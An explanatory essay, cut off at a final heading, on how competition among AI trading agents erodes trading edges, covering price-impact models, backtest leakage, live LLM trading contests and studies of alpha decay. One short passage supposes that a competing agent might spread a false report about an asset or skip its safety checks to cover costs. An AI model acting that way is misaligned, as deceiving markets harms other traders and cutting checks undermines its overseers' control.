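# What happens to an AI's advantage when many AI agents compete in the same arena

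## What is an edge, and why do rivals wear it away?

When several AI systems compete for the same gains, each one's advantage depends on how many others can do what it does. Economists studied this effect among human traders and firms long before AI systems took part, and much of their theory still applies. But unlike earlier competitors, AI systems run at any hour, cost little to copy, and often rely on the same few underlying models.

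An arena is a setting, such as a stock market, an advertising auction or a hiring round, in which agents compete for the same limited gains. An edge, which traders also call alpha, is an expected gain above what an ordinary participant earns at the same risk. Because the gain must be expected, one lucky year does not count as an edge. If an index fund has an expected return of 7% a year, and a trader's equally risky holdings have an expected return of 9%, the trader's edge is 2 percentage points.

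*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt as it works through tasks with several uncertain steps, and act on its environment, all with little or no human oversight. A program that reads company reports, picks shares and sends the orders to a broker by itself would count, but one that only follows a fixed rule, such as selling whenever a price drops 5%, would not. Companies deployed far more agents in 2025 than before, and the rise continued into 2026. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes as a model that learns from large amounts of text to do language tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are LLMs.

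Three terms come from finance. Fundamental value is what an asset is worth given the income it will produce. A bond certain to pay 105 in a year is worth 100 when safe loans pay 5%, even if its current price is 90. Price impact is how much buying raises a price or selling lowers it, as when a buy order for 10,000 shares lifts the price from 50.00 to 50.05. The Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe devised, is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility, which measures how widely returns swing around their average. A share index that beats the risk-free rate by an average of 6 percentage points a year, with a volatility of 15%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4.

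Trading is the best-measured arena for this subject. Exchanges record prices and times, profit is measured in money, and the records go back decades. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (Lee, 2025) uses 738 months of US returns, from July 1963 to December 2024, for eight widely studied stock strategies, all from a public data library. Many strategies also have a known date on which an academic paper first described them, so researchers can compare returns before and after rivals could read about them. The data have two weaknesses. First, identifying an abnormal return requires a model of the normal return, and a wrong model will show edges that do not exist. Second, return records do not show how many traders were using a strategy.

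### One mispriced asset, one trader, nine traders

Suppose an asset sells for G = 10 less than its fundamental value, and each unit bought raises the price by k = 1. The traders know both numbers, choose their quantities independently and at the same time, and all pay the price that results from their combined purchases.

A single trader who buys q units gains 10 − q on each, for a profit of q(10 − q). Profit is highest at q = 5, where the trader makes 5 on each of 5 units, or 25. Buying a sixth unit would lower the profit to 24, because it would also raise the price of the other five. The trader therefore deliberately leaves half of the mispricing in place.

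Now a second trader arrives and finds a gap of 5. Its best reply is to buy 2.5 units. That leaves less of the gap for the first trader, which then does best to cut back to 3.75 units. The second trader's best reply to that is 3.125, and the adjustments shrink until both settle at 3.33. Together they buy 6.67 units, where the single trader bought 5, and each makes about 11.

Lee derives the general case, which is Cournot's model of competing producers with traders in place of the producers. Q is the total that n traders buy, and q is the amount that one of them buys.

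- One more unit brings a trader the gap that remains, G − kQ. It also costs the trader kq, because it raises the price of everything that trader buys. The best quantity is the one at which the two are equal: G − kQ = kq.
- The traders are identical, so Q = nq. Substituting gives q = G/(k(n+1)).
- The mispricing that remains is G − kQ = G/(n+1).
- Each trader's profit is quantity times remaining mispricing, which is G²/(k(n+1)²).

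| Traders | Units each buys | Mispricing left | Profit each | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

As rivals arrive, each trader earns less per unit and buys fewer units, so profit per trader falls with the square of n + 1, while the remaining mispricing falls only with n + 1. Total profit also shrinks, even though the initial mispricing is unchanged. Nine traders could still make 25 between them by buying only 5 units in total, but any one of them would then gain by buying more, since the other eight would bear most of the cost of the higher price.

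The Sharpe ratio follows the same path if we assume that each unit carries the same random gain or loss however many traders there are. With a standard deviation of 10 per unit, the ratio per trading period falls from 0.5 with one trader to 0.1 with nine. Lee calls this an extra assumption. If the random gain or loss changes as more traders enter, the ratio can take a different path.

Real price impact does not follow a straight line either. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the whole Tokyo Stock Exchange, found that the average price move grows with roughly the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. Replacing the straight line with a square root in the same derivation leaves a mispricing of G/(2n+1), which is 3.3 with one trader and 0.5 with nine, a slightly steeper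 decline than before. A straight line may still fairly describe all orders taken together, and *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) is an attempt to reconcile the two patterns. The example also assumes that the price responds to the traders' combined purchases, and *Co-impact* (2018) supports this with data on institutions that trade the same share on the same day.

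More detailed models give similar results. In *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (2011), several informed traders face a dealer who sets the price, and in the last round of trading each buys exactly the quantity in the formula above. *Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization* (2026) adds risk aversion and multiple assets. In that model, a trader gains less from allowing for its own price impact as more traders do the same.

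The example leaves out fees, limits on borrowing, the risk of holding the asset, and differences in what traders know. More rivals shrink the edge, but it can also shrink without them, as Lee proves for the general case. If the remaining mispricing drops from 5 to 1, the number of traders could have grown from one to nine, or there could equally have been one trader throughout while the initial gap shrank from 10 to 2.

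### Why some mispricing has to remain

So far the traders have learned about the mispricing for free. If the research instead costs each of them 1, nine traders break even, because each earns 1 from trading. A tenth would stay out, because its entry would lower everyone's trading profit to 100/121, or about 0.83, which is less than the research costs. Entry could also stop at eight, since the ninth trader gains nothing by entering. With nine traders, a mispricing of 1 remains, which all of them know about but none can profit by removing.

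This is a small version of an argument that Grossman and Stiglitz made in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). They argued that prices cannot fully reflect all available information when traders must pay for research. If prices did, anyone could read the information off them, and traders who had paid for research would do no better than traders who had not, so they would stop paying. But once nobody does research, prices contain no information, and the first trader to do some will profit. Neither situation can last. The market can instead settle into what they call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are wrong by just enough for traders to earn back what they spend on research, and that research keeps the errors from growing.

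In their model, the return on a risky asset has one part that traders can learn for a fee and another that nobody can learn. Traders who don't pay can infer only some of what the others know from the price, because random changes in the asset's supply also affect it. As more traders pay, the advantage of being informed falls, because the price reveals more of the information and each informed trader has fewer uninformed ones to profit from. The first of these effects is absent from the n-trader example, where rivals only bid against each other. It suggests that an edge can fade even when no rival repeats the research, as long as rivals watch the price.

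Surprisingly, extra noise in their model does not make prices less accurate in the end, because it makes information more profitable and draws in just enough additional informed traders to cancel the effect. Cheaper information does make prices more accurate, as it does in the n-trader example. There, entry stops when the remaining mispricing equals the square root of k times the research cost, so cutting that cost from 1 to 0.25 raises the number of traders from nine to nineteen and halves the mispricing to 0.5. If AI agents make research cheaper, which seems likely, both models point to more accurate prices and smaller trading profits for each participant.

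Grossman and Stiglitz could prove these results only for a special case, with normally distributed returns and a particular form of risk aversion, and they called the general versions conjectures. But the core argument requires only that research costs money and that people will not pay for information they can already get from the price.

### What else competition can change

The shrinking edge is one effect of competition. The n-trader example holds two other things fixed: its traders all behave identically, and they can only choose a quantity.

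Similarity between agents matters most when they are wrong. Suppose the asset was correctly priced and all nine traders misread it the same way. They still buy 9 units, push the price 9 above fundamental value, and lose 9 each. If their mistakes had been unrelated, some would have sold while others bought, and the price would probably have moved much less.

Competition can also change how agents behave. The tenth trader, which cannot cover its research costs by honest trading, might spread a false report about the asset to cover them, or skip its own safety checks to save money. Bengio and colleagues use the term "race to the bottom" for competition that leads actors to gradually cut precautions, quality or oversight to get ahead.

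The size of the agents' edges, how similar the agents are, and how honestly they behave can change independently. A market might have tiny edges and a wide variety of honest traders, or large edges and traders who all hold the same positions. So a fall in profits is only weak evidence about whether the agents have become more alike or less honest.

### Who gains when an edge shrinks

In the example, the traders' profits are the sellers' losses. When one trader buys 5 units, each for 5 less than it is worth, the sellers lose 25. When nine traders buy 9 units, each for 1 less than it is worth, the sellers lose 9. Leaving research costs aside, gains and losses cancel in both cases, so adding eight rivals leaves the sellers 16 better off and the traders as a group 16 worse off. A poker table is an arena of this kind, because one player's winnings are another's losses and better play by everyone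 doesn't increase the total money on the table.

Sharpe applied the same reasoning to investment as a whole in 1991. Passive investors hold the entire market and earn its return, so active investors as a group must earn the same return before costs, and less after costs. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, accepts this arithmetic for a fixed set of securities over a single period but argues that it doesn't describe real markets over time. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and indexes add and drop members. Passive investors have to trade each time, often at worse prices than active investors get. Sharpe's active group also includes pension funds that hedge their obligations and central banks that manage a currency. Informed traders can profit from them year after year, even if the group's average return before costs equals the market's.

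Pedersen also argues that markets can raise money for companies only if somebody does the research. If every investor bought a slice of every new company at whatever price it asked, almost anyone could take a company public. Many of those companies would fail, investors would leave, and sound companies could then not raise money either. Pedersen discloses a stake in this conclusion as a principal at the investment firm AQR. The argument seems right, but it shows only that some research is necessary, not how much is worth paying for.

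In the n-trader example, going from one trader to nine cuts the mispricing from 5 to 1 but raises research spending from 1 to 9, because all nine traders pay to discover the same fact. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra 8 in spending depends on its value to people outside the trade, such as a company deciding whether to build a factory. Grossman and Stiglitz expressly left open the question of information's social benefit. The case for competition is simpler in an ordinary product market, where rival sellers undercut each other, which lowers prices and lets some people buy who could not afford to before.

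## Do AI trading agents have an edge to begin with?

Competition can erode an AI trading agent's edge only if the agent has one. Papers on LLM trading systems often report returns well above the market's, but most of those returns come from backtests, in which a strategy trades on past prices as if they were live. Backtests can overstate the returns of any strategy, and they overstate those of LLMs for an additional reason.

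### Backtests on years the model has read about

An LLM's training data end at a date called the training cutoff. Suppose a researcher tests a model with an October 2023 cutoff by asking whether to buy Nvidia shares in January 2023. Even if the prompt contains nothing later than January, the training data include months of articles about Nvidia's rise that year and the reasons for it. The model can therefore "predict" the rise without forecasting skill, but it won't have this help when it trades in the present.

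*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents before and after their model's knowledge cutoff. All five ran on GPT-4o, which has an October 2023 cutoff, and traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the middle half of 2021 and the second half of 2024. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, 13.8% and 13.4%, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower after the cutoff, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

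Two periods can differ in many ways even when the index rises equally, and by 2024 the agents may also have faced more capable rivals. But other tests in the same paper suggest that the agents relied on memory. On 2,000 questions about past prices and market events, GPT-4o and two other models averaged 85% to 93% accuracy, depending on the type of question. And when Li and colleagues altered the news, prices and indicators that the agents received, 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. Not every altered headline should change a prediction, but these shares look too high for agents that rely on their inputs.

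The paper also describes the returns as collapsing to "a statistical zero", which is a stronger claim than its figures support. The agents kept between 28% and 50% of their earlier returns. But the market rose 13%, so an agent could have earned those remaining returns just by holding shares.

Leakage explains only part of the performance in some backtests. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, describes a project that trained a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. Strategies built on two ordinary models, with no such limit on their training text, had Sharpe ratios of 1.53 and 1.76. The project's own strategy reached 0.95, so at least 54% to 62% of the apparent forecasting skill was real.

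Future information can also leak into a test through the data feed. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a simple rule that buys a share for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, which treated evening headlines as if they were known at that afternoon's close. With the correct publication times, it lost 0.07% per trade. Many published results also leave out trading costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found explicit costs in only 47 of 80 tested systems.

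### Live contests

Live trading rules out leakage, because nobody has yet written about the outcome. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the AI lab Nof1. In its first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, six LLMs each started with $10,000 of real money and traded cryptocurrencies. They used the same prompts and traded for just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists Alibaba's Qwen3 Max first with $12,231 and DeepSeek second with $10,489. The other four lost between 42% and 59%, and the combined $60,000 fell to about $42,300. Nof1's founder conceded in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* that LLMs handle series of numbers poorly and that the contest gave them little else, so the set-up was fairly weak.

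Larger and longer tests followed. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports on ten models that traded mainly currencies. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two groups of agents that their company's customers configured. The first group, DX Terminal Pro, traded memecoins (cryptocurrencies started as jokes) with real money. The second, DXAP, traded mostly with simulated money at live prices.

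| Test | Agents | Length | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | 6 | Just over 2 weeks | 2 made money | ForkLog |
| DeepFund | 9 | 24 trading days | 1 made money; the S&P 500 index fell 6.9% | Ren and colleagues |
| Agentic Trader | 10 | 6 weeks | Returns from +9.9% to −15.1% | HKU Business School |
| DX Terminal Pro | 3,505 | 3 weeks | 16% made money | Barton and colleagues |
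| DXAP | About 100 at a time | 10 weeks | 15% made money in the last week, against 53% of human traders | Barton and colleagues |

The DX Terminal Pro agents paid a 2.3% fee on every trade, which must explain part of their losses. The DXAP losses came to $217,000 by late July and would still have been $148,000 without fees. The human traders in the comparison came from a leaderboard, so they may be better than average, but the simulated accounts ignored price impact, which favored the agents. Barton and colleagues also tried 16 mechanical rules for closing the agents' positions. Most reduced the losses, but none produced a profit, so poor exits cannot be the whole problem. I give these results more weight than most company research because a firm that runs trading agents has little reason to exaggerate how badly they do.

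LLM agents have also struggled to trade options, which pay out according to where a price ends up. In *LiveOption* (2026), a benchmark for options trading, their typical returns were negative in every task.

### Why a few weeks cannot separate skill from luck

Suppose a trader's true Sharpe ratio is S and the returns in different periods are independent. After T years, the measured average return lies about S√T standard errors above the risk-free rate. The usual standard of evidence is two standard errors, which takes 4/S² years to reach. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good over a long period, needs four years to show that the result was not luck. Showing this in six weeks would require a Sharpe ratio of about 6, and in two weeks about 10. Showing an edge over an index works the same way, with the index return in place of the risk-free rate.

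The winner's result is even weaker evidence of skill when many agents compete. If ten unskilled agents each have an independent 5% chance of a result that looks skilful, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will get such a result.

LLMs also add randomness. Wang ran the same model over the same period with different random seeds, and the returns of two runs differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The best and worst of the six models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A live contest can't be rerun over the same days to average out this noise. Rankings do seem unstable. Qwen and DeepSeek, the top two in Alpha Arena's first season, were both down about 40% shortly after the following season ended, if figures from Aigazine, a minor news site, are right.

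Results also depend on the period tested. Ren and colleagues note that the two versions of StockBench, a benchmark on recent share prices, produced opposite results. Most models failed to beat buying and holding the shares in the first version. Most did beat it in the second, but holding had returned only 0.4%.

### A test built to find an edge

Wang's benchmark addresses several of these problems. It replays three periods in the US market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the decline of 2022, and the rise from January to November 2026. Once a week, an agent sees prices, indicators and correctly timed headlines for 56 large companies and chooses what to hold. Wang then estimates how much of each return came from exposure to the whole market or to broad styles, such as growth shares, and counts only the remainder as alpha.

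In 91 runs of six models, no run had an alpha statistically distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence that the agents had no edge, because the standard error for a single run was about 7 percentage points a year, so a true edge of 5 points would probably not be detectable in one run. The average alpha across all the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so a typical agent is very unlikely to have a positive edge.

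The raw returns look no better. With company names and dates hidden, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1% in 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 12.1%. In 2022 they lost less than the fund did, but mainly because they kept over half their money out of stocks. Wang also replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and the agents' own choices did about as well as the random ones. Removing the headlines made no measurable difference to returns.

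This rules out fairly little. The models were small or mid-sized, they decided once a week, and they traded some of the most closely watched companies in the world, where rivals have probably left little mispricing. A stronger model might do better, although Barton and colleagues found no measurable difference in decision quality among three leading models given the same 416 recorded trading situations. Ren and colleagues do cite some positive evidence, from a study in which ChatGPT's reading of headlines predicted the next day's returns, though less well as LLM use spread.

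### What professional firms do with LLMs

Professional investors mostly use LLMs for research. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary by Sury, a finance professor at the University of Texas at Austin, describes three examples. The hedge fund manager Man Group uses a system called AlphaGPT to draft the reasoning behind trades and flag anomalies in data. At D.E. Shaw, trading desks build their own tools under central rules, and at Bridgewater a portfolio manager must approve any trade the firm's system suggests. AlphaGPT also generates, codes and backtests trading ideas by itself, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers.

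These accounts describe how the firms work but not what they earn from it. Even if funds that adopted LLMs beat the others, the LLMs might not be the cause. Funds with more money, better data and stronger staff can adopt new tools sooner, and would probably have earned more anyway. A convincing comparison would have to show that the gap opened only after adoption and that nothing else changed at the same time.

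Large institutions have not yet handed trading over to autonomous agents. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, found that AI usually supplies one component of a larger system, such as a price forecast. Ordinary software then places the orders within fixed limits, and human traders can step in. As of February 2026, FMSB knew of no generative AI that traded directly, and it described autonomous interaction between AI systems as "not yet a reality in financial markets". Its evidence came from discussions with its members, who have some interest in showing that existing controls are enough.

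Reports from later in the year suggest wider use of AI without much more autonomy. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production. The human traders in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents, though they have a stake in the question. Adoption figures also need caution because firms have no agreed definition of what counts, as *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) points out.

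The agents that trade with the least supervision are mostly in retail cryptocurrency markets, where they have done badly, while the institutions that move the most money keep people in charge. This limits what anyone can observe about competition between agents. Ren and colleagues found no study that records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. Nearly all the evidence on how trading agents affect each other comes from simulations or from agents run by a single operator.

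Some firms may have successful agents that nobody outside knows about. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, an essay for professional investors, argues that a working strategy earns more in the market than it could through publicity. Secrecy also protects a strategy from imitators, and in the n-trader example a single imitator cuts a lone trader's profit from 25 to about 11. Companies that sell trading bots, by contrast, have an incentive to publish every impressive backtest. Public results therefore probably overstate what the bots on sale can do and miss some of what the best private systems can do. It is hard to tell how much they miss, because a firm whose agents had failed would probably keep quiet too.

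## How fast does a trading edge fade once others adopt it?

Few AI agents have shown an edge in public, so the best measurements of how edges fade come from older strategies that academics discovered and published. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 traits, such as a recent rise in price, that 80 earlier studies had used to predict share returns. For each trait, the strategy was to buy the fifth of US shares with the best predicted returns and sell short the fifth with the worst. (Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, which pays off if the price falls.) The average strategy earned 0.58% a month over the years the original study covered, and 58% less than that after publication.

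### Luck, readers and cheap computers

Part of that fall comes from luck in the original results rather than from rivals. Researchers test many predictors, and journals publish the ones that worked, including some that worked by luck and won't keep working in new data. McLean and Pontiff measured this effect by looking at returns between the end of a study's data and its publication, a gap of 56 months on average, when few traders could have read the study. Returns in that gap were 26% lower than in the original data.

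Luck therefore explains at most 26 percentage points of the fall, and possibly less, because some traders may have seen early drafts. The other 32 points are a minimum estimate of the effect of readers' trading. On these averages, a strategy that earned 1% a month in the original data would then earn 0.74% a month until publication and 0.42% afterward.

Trading also became cheaper over the same decades, which could have lowered returns even without publication. To remove the effect of anything that affected all strategies at once, McLean and Pontiff compared each strategy with the average strategy in the same month. The fall after publication was still 53%, but the fall before publication rose to 31%. Subtracting the second from the first, as before, leaves about 22 percentage points due to publication, rather than 32.

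Other records suggest that readers traded on the published strategies. After a strategy was published, trading volume rose in the shares it selected, and short sellers concentrated more on those selected for sale. The strategy's returns also began to move more closely with those of already published strategies, as one would expect if the same funds were trading all of them.

Still, publication may matter less than these results suggest. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compared published predictors with ratios selected from 29,000 built mechanically from company accounts. Each selected ratio had predicted returns over the years a published study covered. After those years, the ratios kept 51% of their returns and the published predictors kept 53%. If publication were the main cause of the fall, the ratios should have kept more.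 But many of them captured the same ideas as published studies, so readers' trades could have eroded the returns of both.

Returns from the ratios that had worked best from 1963 to 1980 were no lower, on average, from 1981 to 2004. If the early results had been luck, they would have vanished straight away. After 2004, returns dropped to 40% of the pre-1981 level. Systematically Biased's finance blog post *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability* describes a similar break in pairs trading, which bets that two shares that usually move together will come back into line. The post links the break to cheaper computers, easier access to data and automated trading. An edge can apparently survive in public data for decades, until enough traders can easily find and use it. Publication makes an edge easier to find, and AI probably will too.

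It is harder to say how quickly returns fall. In McLean and Pontiff's yearly estimates, strategies earned about 30% of their original return in the third year after publication, 26% in the fourth, 65% in the fifth and 42% after that. Those swings are mostly noise, and McLean and Pontiff knew of no theory for how long the decline should take.

Lee (2025), in *Not All Factors Crowd Equally*, fitted curves to eight well-known strategies. The clearest decline was in momentum, which buys recent winners and sells recent losers. Its Sharpe ratio, measured over three-year windows, fell from about 1.5 in the mid-1990s to about 0.25. Lee's curve, in which the second halving takes twice as long as the first, explained 65% of the variation. An exponential curve, which halves in every equal period, explained 61%. If Lee's curve is right, momentum's decline has no single half-life. But the two fits are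 too close to show which curve is right, particularly since Lee left out the windows with negative Sharpe ratios.

For value investing, which means buying shares that look cheap relative to the company's accounts, no curve explained more than 7%. Lee's explanation is that investors compute momentum in much the same way but disagree about which shares are cheap. From 2016, momentum's Sharpe ratio averaged 0.15, rather than the 0.30 predicted from its earlier trend. The shortfall grew along with trading in exchange-traded funds that offer such strategies to the public. Crowding could explain this, but any two quantities that drift steadily over the same years will correlate.

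### Trading on GPT-4's reading of the news

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) comes closest to directly measuring how an LLM's trading edge fades. Lopez-Lira and Tang collected headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024, all published after GPT-4's stated training cutoff so that the model would not have seen the outcomes in training. For each headline, they asked GPT-4 whether the news was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term, with "unknown" also allowed. Their simulated portfolio bought shares in companies with good news and sold short those with bad news.

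Prices respond to news in two stages. Suppose a share closes at 100 and the company announces a large contract that evening. The share opens at 103 the next morning and drifts up to 103.40 during the day. Only someone who already held the share gains from the jump to 103. A trader who reads the headline and buys at the opening can earn only the later drift.

GPT-4 was very good at predicting the price jump after overnight news. A portfolio that could have traded before the news would have gained on 93% of days, by 3.06% on average. The drift portfolio, which traders could have held, gained on 58% of days and earned 0.34% a day before costs, for a Sharpe ratio of 2.97. About three-quarters of that return came from selling short after bad news. The drift continued at 0.19% on the second day and then stopped.

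The drift was much stronger in small companies. Prices adjusted almost at once to earnings reports and clinical trial results, but they drifted after news of insiders' share dealings. Because the portfolio replaced nearly all its holdings every day, a cost of 0.2% for each purchase and later sale was enough to wipe out the profit.

The Sharpe ratio of the drift portfolio fell steeply over the sample. The standard errors below are approximate and use the earlier rule for separating skill from luck, which is one divided by the square root of the number of years.

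| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

A steady percentage decline from the first figure to the last would give a half-life of about 12 months. But the first and last periods are short, so their figures are noisy. They differ by only about two standard errors, and no change from one period to the next is larger than 1.3 standard errors. The decline is probably real, but its speed is very uncertain.

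Lopez-Lira and Tang think the spread of LLMs contributed to the drop from 6.54 to 3.68. In their theoretical model, traders who adopt a good LLM act immediately on the same reading of the news, so the first price already reflects most of the information and drifts less afterward. They note that hedge funds' use of generative AI rose sharply in 2022. However, most of the drop came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and GPT-4 appeared only in March 2023, so rivals running GPT-4 did not cause the reduction in drift in early 2022.

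Market conditions could also explain the fall. Share prices dropped in 2022 and rose in 2023, and a strategy that earns most of its money after bad news may do better in bad years. Older news-reading software may also have improved. The earliest results would also look best if the model's training data included information from late 2021. But in a comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 did better in the later part of the sample, which does not fit that explanation.

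The authors call the decline "suggestive evidence" and say that changing market conditions could have contributed and that a direct test is difficult. The decline is less clear for news released during trading hours, which they attribute to a small sample. A better test would measure whether the drift shrank most in the shares and kinds of news that LLM users trade most.

Even the October 2025 version of their paper has data only up to May 2024. Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, tested LLaMA-3, an open model from Meta, on news from after the model's release through January 2026. Portfolios based on its reading of the news made money after costs of 0.05% per trade, and also under stricter assumptions about costs and trade size. Kirtac used a different news feed and trained the model further for the task, so this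 result does not extend the earlier series. But it is some evidence that trading on a model's reading of the news could still be profitable after May 2024.

Wang's agents gained nothing measurable from headlines in 2026. They traded only large companies, where Lopez-Lira and Tang also found little drift, so the two results are compatible. Some evidence suggests that public text also contains edges that fade more slowly. *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026) treated twelve OpenAI models from 2021 to 2025 as summaries of what was public at each date. The information in them correlated with later returns, beyond what standard valuation measures captured.

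A model that reads only numbers shows a similar decline. For *Trading with the Devil* (2025), researchers retrained Google's forecasting model TimesFM every week on the latest 12 months of data, and the model's Sharpe ratio fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. They suggest the market was absorbing the signals of such models. But neither version of TimesFM caused a sudden drop when it was released, so traders copying this particular model were probably not the main cause.

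### A formula for the half-life

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, offer a general formula for the half-life h of an edge:

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which an edge fades without AI, and δ is the extra rate that AI traders add. The formula contains ln 2, about 0.693, because a quantity that shrinks at a constant rate r halves in time 0.693/r. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of about 58 months before AI. They put the current half-life at 18 months, which requires a total rate of 0.0385 a month. That means δ must be about 0.027, so AI would be causing over two-thirds of the decay.

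They calculate δ as Nφρa/λ, where N is the number of institutions, φ is the share that use AI, ρ is the similarity of their signals, a is how aggressively they trade, and λ is the price impact. Three channels drive the decay.

The simplest is crowding. Firms that train similar models on the same data find the same mispricing and close it together.

Trading on a signal can also degrade it. Suppose a signal used to predict a 10% return, and AI traders now bid most of that away. A model retrained on recent prices would pick up only what remains. In Meng and Chen's equations, the estimated effect shrinks by a factor of θ/(θ + δ), or 0.31 with the figures above, so the retrained model would predict about 3.1%. New mispricings keep appearing, and these offset the loss while few firms use AI. Past some level of adoption they no longer do, and as one signal stops working, firms crowd into the others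 and exhaust those sooner. This account seems to leave out that the retrained model's lower prediction is correct and should lead to less trading on the signal, which would slow the decline.

The third channel is an investment race. Firms respond to falling profits by buying more data, more computing power and better models, and each upgrade makes trading edges fade faster. A firm that stops spending falls behind, so they all continue, even if every firm would earn more if they all spent less. Managers also have a career reason to keep up, because one who loses money with the same tools as everyone else has a safer job than one who loses it with unusual tools. Meng and Chen call the outcome a Red Queen equilibrium, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay where she is.

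They conclude that in this equilibrium the firms' combined profits from AI only just cover their spending on it, much as entry in the n-trader example stops once profits only cover the research. But the firms in their model have different costs, so only the last firm to find AI worthwhile breaks even, and firms with lower costs should still make money.

### Does the formula hold up?

The channels are plausible, but the numbers are poorly supported. The paper presents the 18 months as a result of the model, but its calibration table lists them as an input used to calculate δ. The paper attributes the 58 months to McLean and Pontiff, who did not estimate a half-life and whose yearly figures do not decline steadily.

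The formula also conflates how long a mispricing lasts with how long a strategy's edge lasts. In the GPT-4 results, a single mispricing lasted about two days, while the strategy's Sharpe ratio took roughly a year to halve. In Meng and Chen's equations, θ is the rate at which single mispricings close, and new ones constantly replace them. So, leaving out the retraining effect, adding more AI traders lowers the strategy's profit to a new level, where it stays instead of continuing to halve.

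The model also treats similarity oddly. If ρ is zero, then δ is zero, so any number of AI firms could trade on an edge without wearing it down. But ρ describes whether the firms share the same errors, and firms with unrelated errors can still compete an edge away because they see the same true mispricing. Their errors cancel out, so their combined orders push the price towards the right value at least as reliably as the orders of firms that share errors.

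Meng and Chen also say that each additional AI adopter shortens the half-life by more than the one before. But under their formula, if price impact is fixed, each additional adopter shortens it by less. In that case δ rises in proportion to adoption, and we can scale it so that the half-life is 18 months at 70% adoption, which they assume is the current level.

| Institutions using AI | Half-life in months |
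|---|---|
| 0% | 57.8 |
| 20% | 35.4 |
| 40% | 25.5 |
| 60% | 20.0 |
| 80% | 16.4 |
| 100% | 13.9 |

The first 20 percentage points of adoption shorten the edge's half-life by 22 months, and the last 20 shorten it by only 2.5. Each step adds the same amount to the decay rate, but that addition shortens the half-life less as the rate grows. The mistake seems to come from misreading the curve. Meng and Chen state that the half-life is a convex function of adoption, and a falling convex curve gets flatter.

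In their preferred version, price impact falls as adoption rises, which strengthens the effect of later adopters but doesn't change the pattern much. If the errors that AI firms share vary as much as the asset's value does, price impact falls by 14% at full adoption, and the first step removes 21 months while the last removes 3. So if the formula were right, most of the damage would happen while AI was still rare, and moving from 70% adoption to 100% would remove only another four or five months.

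The empirical section can't confirm the numbers, because it rests largely on simulated data. Meng and Chen tuned synthetic data to resemble real filings and returns. In that data, institutions' portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024, and the typical quantitative fund's edge shrank from 3.6% to 1.0% a year. They also tuned the decline in the funds' edge to match a half-life that shortens to 18 months, so the decline isn't evidence for that half-life.

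They did count how often institutions mention AI in real filings, and this rose more than fiftyfold, but institutions can easily mention AI without using it. They also describe good tests on real data, such as comparing funds that rely on text with other funds before and after each major LLM release, but the main text gives only the results they expect, not actual findings. To their credit, they say that no one has yet established a causal link between AI adoption and faster decay.

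### What makes an edge last

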